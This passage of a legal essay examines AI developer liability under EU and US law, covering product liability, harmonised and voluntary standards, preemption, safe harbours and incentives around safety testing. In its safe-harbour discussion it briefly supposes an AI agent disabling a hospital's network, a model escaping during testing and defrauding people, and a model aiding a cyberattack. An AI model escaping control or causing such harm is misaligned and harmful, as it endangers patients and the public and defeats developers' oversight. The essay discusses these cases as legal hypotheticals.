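| AI Act requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | From 2 August 2028 |

The Directive originally covered products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, and the old directive covered earlier ones. Neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union corrected the mistake in May 2026.

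If a company launches an emergency triage system in January 2027 and it injures someone that summer, the Directive applies, but the AI Act's high-risk requirements are not yet mandatory, so breaching one creates no presumption. To get a presumption, the victim would need to rely on a breach of another safety law, an obvious malfunction or the rule on excessive difficulty. The duties for new general-purpose models already apply, so their uncertain status is the more urgent question. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

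Uneven progress on national legislation is another complication. By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed the new law on 8 October and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

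A victim in a country that missed the deadline for transposing the Directive cannot sue a developer directly under it, because an untransposed directive does not impose obligations on private companies. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

Member states generally may not make the rules stricter or weaker, but some differences will remain. Finland, for example, will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

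### Suing for fault instead

The Directive leaves ordinary fault-based claims under national law in place. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. Wagner (2025) explains in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0* that the proposal would have created no new liability, only rules on access to evidence and presumptions about fault and causation.

Article 4 of the proposal would have made causation easier to prove, whereas negligence per se leaves the claimant to prove it. If a defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage that occurred, and the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how, for providers of high-risk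 systems, the presumption would have required a breach of obligations in the AI Act.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it did not expect the EU's Parliament and Council to agree, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Wagner had seen no good reason for the proposal. He expected it to matter mainly for discrimination, violations of personality rights and purely financial loss, and thought national law already dealt with the first two.

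Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, anyone who culpably breaches a law intended to protect another person must compensate that person for the resulting damage. Courts ask whether the law protects individuals and not only the general public, whether the victim is one of those individuals, and whether the law was meant to prevent this kind of harm. These tests are close to the American ones, but section 823(2) creates a separate claim. The claimant must also establish fault, though courts tend to presume it if the law describes the required conduct precisely.

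In the diesel emissions litigation, buyers' negligence claims depended on whether the EU's vehicle approval rules were meant to protect them. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the rules did not protect buyers from an unwanted purchase. In March 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that they did protect individual buyers as well as the public. Three months later, the German court changed course and allowed buyers damages of 5 to 15 percent of the price, even if the manufacturer had only been negligent.

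A claimant could try the same argument with the AI Act. Section 823(2) can cover financial loss and companies can sue under it, so it could help some victims whom the Directive excludes. Courts have not yet decided which AI Act duties protect individuals in this sense, and the general-purpose duties would again be the hardest case.

### What meeting a harmonised standard proves

Developers will often answer a claim by showing that they followed a technical standard. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a system or model that meets a harmonised standard also meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. American courts generally treat compliance with voluntary standards only as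 evidence of care.

Conformity with these standards makes Article 10(2)(b) harder to use, because the claimant must show that the product violated the requirement despite meeting the standard. The claimant can still prove that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which relied on draft legislation, argues that conformity would make liability "much more difficult, if not impossible" to establish, but that claim is too strong for the final text.

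Complying with a harmonised standard does not normally give a manufacturer a defence. Article 11 of the Product Liability Directive exempts a manufacturer if the defect was due to compliance with legal requirements, and the recitals limit this to cases where compliance was "precisely the reason" for the defect. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a developer can usually satisfy the AI Act in another way. If a system for sorting emergency patients met a standard for average accuracy but regularly misjudged small children, the manufacturer would still be liable for the resulting harm, because the standard didn't require that mistake.

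## Using voluntary standards and legal compliance as evidence of care

If no statute applies to the accident, an American claimant can still sue for ordinary negligence, and the jury must decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Both sides will probably cite technical standards. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for organisations that build or use AI, and auditors can certify that a company follows it.

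Departing from a voluntary standard is not negligence per se, because the standard is not a law. A claimant can still present the departure to the jury as evidence of negligence, usually through an expert witness, and a defendant can present compliance as evidence of reasonable care in the same way.

### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for the loss of coal barges that sank under tow in a storm off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather reports. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo, but only some tugs of the time carried one. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology, and that courts must ultimately decide what precautions are required.

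A developer cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors skip the same safety test, and departing from common practice does not prove that it was careless. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) argue in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that AI standards in particular deserve less weight, because custom is persuasive when it reflects what a trade has learned from experience, and these standards appeared before there was much experience to learn from.

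*Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. This is true in that jurors may hear about the standards, but they may give them little weight. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly concern how a company manages risk, so a certificate shows that the company had a process but not that a particular model was safe.

A standard's status changes when a law makes it mandatory. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a federal court in Michigan treated the electricity industry's safety code only as evidence of negligence. But the company had also breached a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and that breach supported negligence per se. California's SB 53 could similarly change the status of the NIST framework, because a large developer that commits to following it in its own published framework must then do so.

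### A survey of 107 cases

To study how courts use standards, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", along with terms for negligence and defective design. They also searched for particular standards bodies by name. They reviewed the results by hand and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way. Many of the cases they describe involve ladders, vehicles and industrial machinery.

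Courts almost never treated compliance as conclusive evidence of care, and they rarely treated a violation as enough by itself to prove breach. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), for example, a federal judge in Georgia let jurors consider ISO standards as "one of the factors" but would not instruct them that a violation was automatically a breach.

Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the parties fought over whether the jury should hear about a standard. Some judges excluded workplace safety rules from cases against manufacturers because the rules were addressed to employers. AI companies will have similar disputes, since a standard for the hospital that uses a model may not apply to the company that trained it.

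A standard's publication date also affects what it can be used to prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let claimants use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. Someone injured by an AI model in 2026 might therefore use a 2028 testing standard to show that a test was possible, but would need other evidence that the developer should have known to run it.

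The survey has serious limits, some of which Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge. It covers only reported decisions, which leaves out most settlements, and it does not count how often each side won. Hurwitz and Lu also gave their outlines and case summaries to ChatGPT, which looked for further patterns and drafted the analysis for them to revise. Their checks included asking the chatbot whether it had made anything up. At least one error remained, in a footnote that merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York federal case into a single decision by a Michigan court. The main finding is still credible because it is consistent with *The T.J. Hooper* and the Restatements, but the survey can't show how much a standard affects a verdict.

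### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In 2019, a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked car in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides and injuring her boyfriend. Tesla wanted to show the jury SAE J3016, a voluntary engineering document that sorts driving automation into levels. Tesla classed its system as Level 2, which means a human driver must supervise it at all times. The claimants asked the judge to exclude the document as unfairly prejudicial, but she disagreed and let Tesla use it.

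In August 2025, the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. J3016 supported Tesla's argument that the driver should have been watching the road. But J3016 is a set of definitions rather than a safety test, so jurors could not use it to judge whether Tesla had done enough to keep drivers attentive or whether the name "Autopilot" had misled them.

### Obeying the law as a defence

Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second), a developer that has obeyed every relevant statute can still be found negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Section 16 of the Restatement (Third) keeps that rule but adds that a defendant is not negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute forbids. For example, if a privacy law barred a company from storing users' conversations, a jury could not find it negligent for failing to search old ones for warning signs.

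The Institute's separate Restatement on product liability also gives violations more weight than compliance. Under section 4, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce, while compliance is only a factor to consider in deciding whether a product is defective. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court went further in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), holding that jurors in certain design-defect cases may not hear evidence of compliance with regulations or industry standards because it diverts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct.

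The usual justification for not treating compliance as conclusive proof of care is that safety laws set minimums. Under Geistfeld's theory of deference, compliance should count for more if the legislature considered the precaution at issue. SB 53 leaves most precautions to the developer, so obeying it is weak evidence that a particular release was reasonable. Compliance is more useful as a defense against punitive damages, which typically require something like conscious disregard for safety. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally refused to award them against defendants who had met the relevant standards.

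### Preemption and safe harbours

Federal law can displace a state tort claim altogether (preemption). Congress may do this expressly, as it did for some claims about medical devices that federal regulators had approved. Courts may also infer preemption from a conflict between federal and state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court held that federal approval of a drug's label did not block a claim that the warning was inadequate. A federal AI law that only required companies to publish safety reports would probably not preempt negligence claims unless Congress said otherwise.

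In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and called for legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot abolish state tort law by itself. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers events up to July 2026, says that ordinary negligence clearly applies to AI developers. It also describes a bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that would impose a federal duty of care toward users.

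States can also create safe harbours, which protect defendants who meet stated conditions. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met federal safety standards, but a claimant can rebut the presumption by showing that the standards were inadequate. Michigan made compliance an almost complete defence for manufacturers of approved drugs, but has since repealed that law.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, offered a comparable defence. Only the state attorney general could enforce either law, so neither defence protected companies from an injured person's negligence suit. A 2025 California law instead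 removes a defence, barring defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

### Trading certification for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much broader safe harbour. A government commission would license private regulators, and AI developers could choose to join one. The regulator would set safety and security standards and audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

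Ball compares AI with electricity and telephone networks. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks making AI developers pay for every misuse of a general-purpose technology would be similarly unworkable. He also objects to letting judges and juries without particular expertise write the first real safety standards. He would still hold developers liable for some of their own accidents, such as a model that escaped during testing and defrauded people.

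In the earlier hypothetical, a customer's AI agent disabled a hospital's network after the developer had skipped a promised test. Under the proposal, the injured patients could no longer sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. They would have to prove something like gross negligence or persuade the private regulator to revoke the developer's protection, and it is unclear whether a later revocation would help them.

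Ball's outline includes no fund to compensate people who lose their claims. *Catastrophic Liability* describes a different arrangement for nuclear power, where US law caps operators' liability but ensures that insurance can compensate victims quickly. It also argues that AI companies should stay responsible for misuse, as nuclear operators do if poor security lets a third party cause harm. The telephone analogy is weak here too, because AI developers train their models to refuse some requests and can often monitor how customers use them.

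Developers might also all choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove protection from every company that regulator had certified. Companies would then have a reason to avoid a lax regulator, but the penalty is so severe that the commission might hesitate to use it. Finding independent regulators would also be difficult. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the main outside testing groups, which still depend on those companies for access to models.

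### A company's own policies and tests

In a young industry, a company's internal rules may be the most specific standard available. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a criminal case in Massachusetts, a truck without a working back-up alarm killed a police officer. The company's safety policy required the alarm, and the state's highest court treated the breach as evidence of negligence. But a policy does not usually create a new duty to strangers. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts typically require proof that someone relied on the company's promise or that it increased the risk.

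Either side can use test results as evidence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week before it released GPT-4o. OpenAI replied in court that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health, and cited its published scorecard. If the case reaches trial, jurors may have to decide whether those tests were good enough as well as whether the model passed them.

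### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for risks. A careful test record can show diligence, but it can also help prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Lawyers know this problem from toxic chemical cases. He thinks it is worse for AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

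The incentive can also affect how a company releases a model. If customers use the model through the company's servers, the logs may contain evidence that the model helped with a cyberattack. If the company publishes the weights, which is riskier, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms, or that fail to hire independent auditors. He doubts this would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking their work. Earlier, in 2024, he wrote that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

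One reply is that lawsuits also uncover information. To prove carelessness, claimants must investigate a company's decisions, and they can demand its internal documents through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Ramakrishnan accepts this and cites research showing that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls. Mandatory disclosure also helps, since a company that must publish its risk assessments gains less by keeping quiet. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that good documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability.

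These replies address the hiding of test results better than the failure to test. Discovery cannot produce the results of a test that nobody ran, and SB 53 does not require any specific test. A jury could still find that failing to test was careless, as Hand did with the missing radios, but the claimant would have to show what the test would have revealed. Ramakrishnan is also predicting the effect of incentives, without measuring how AI companies behave. Some developers do publish alarming results. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.
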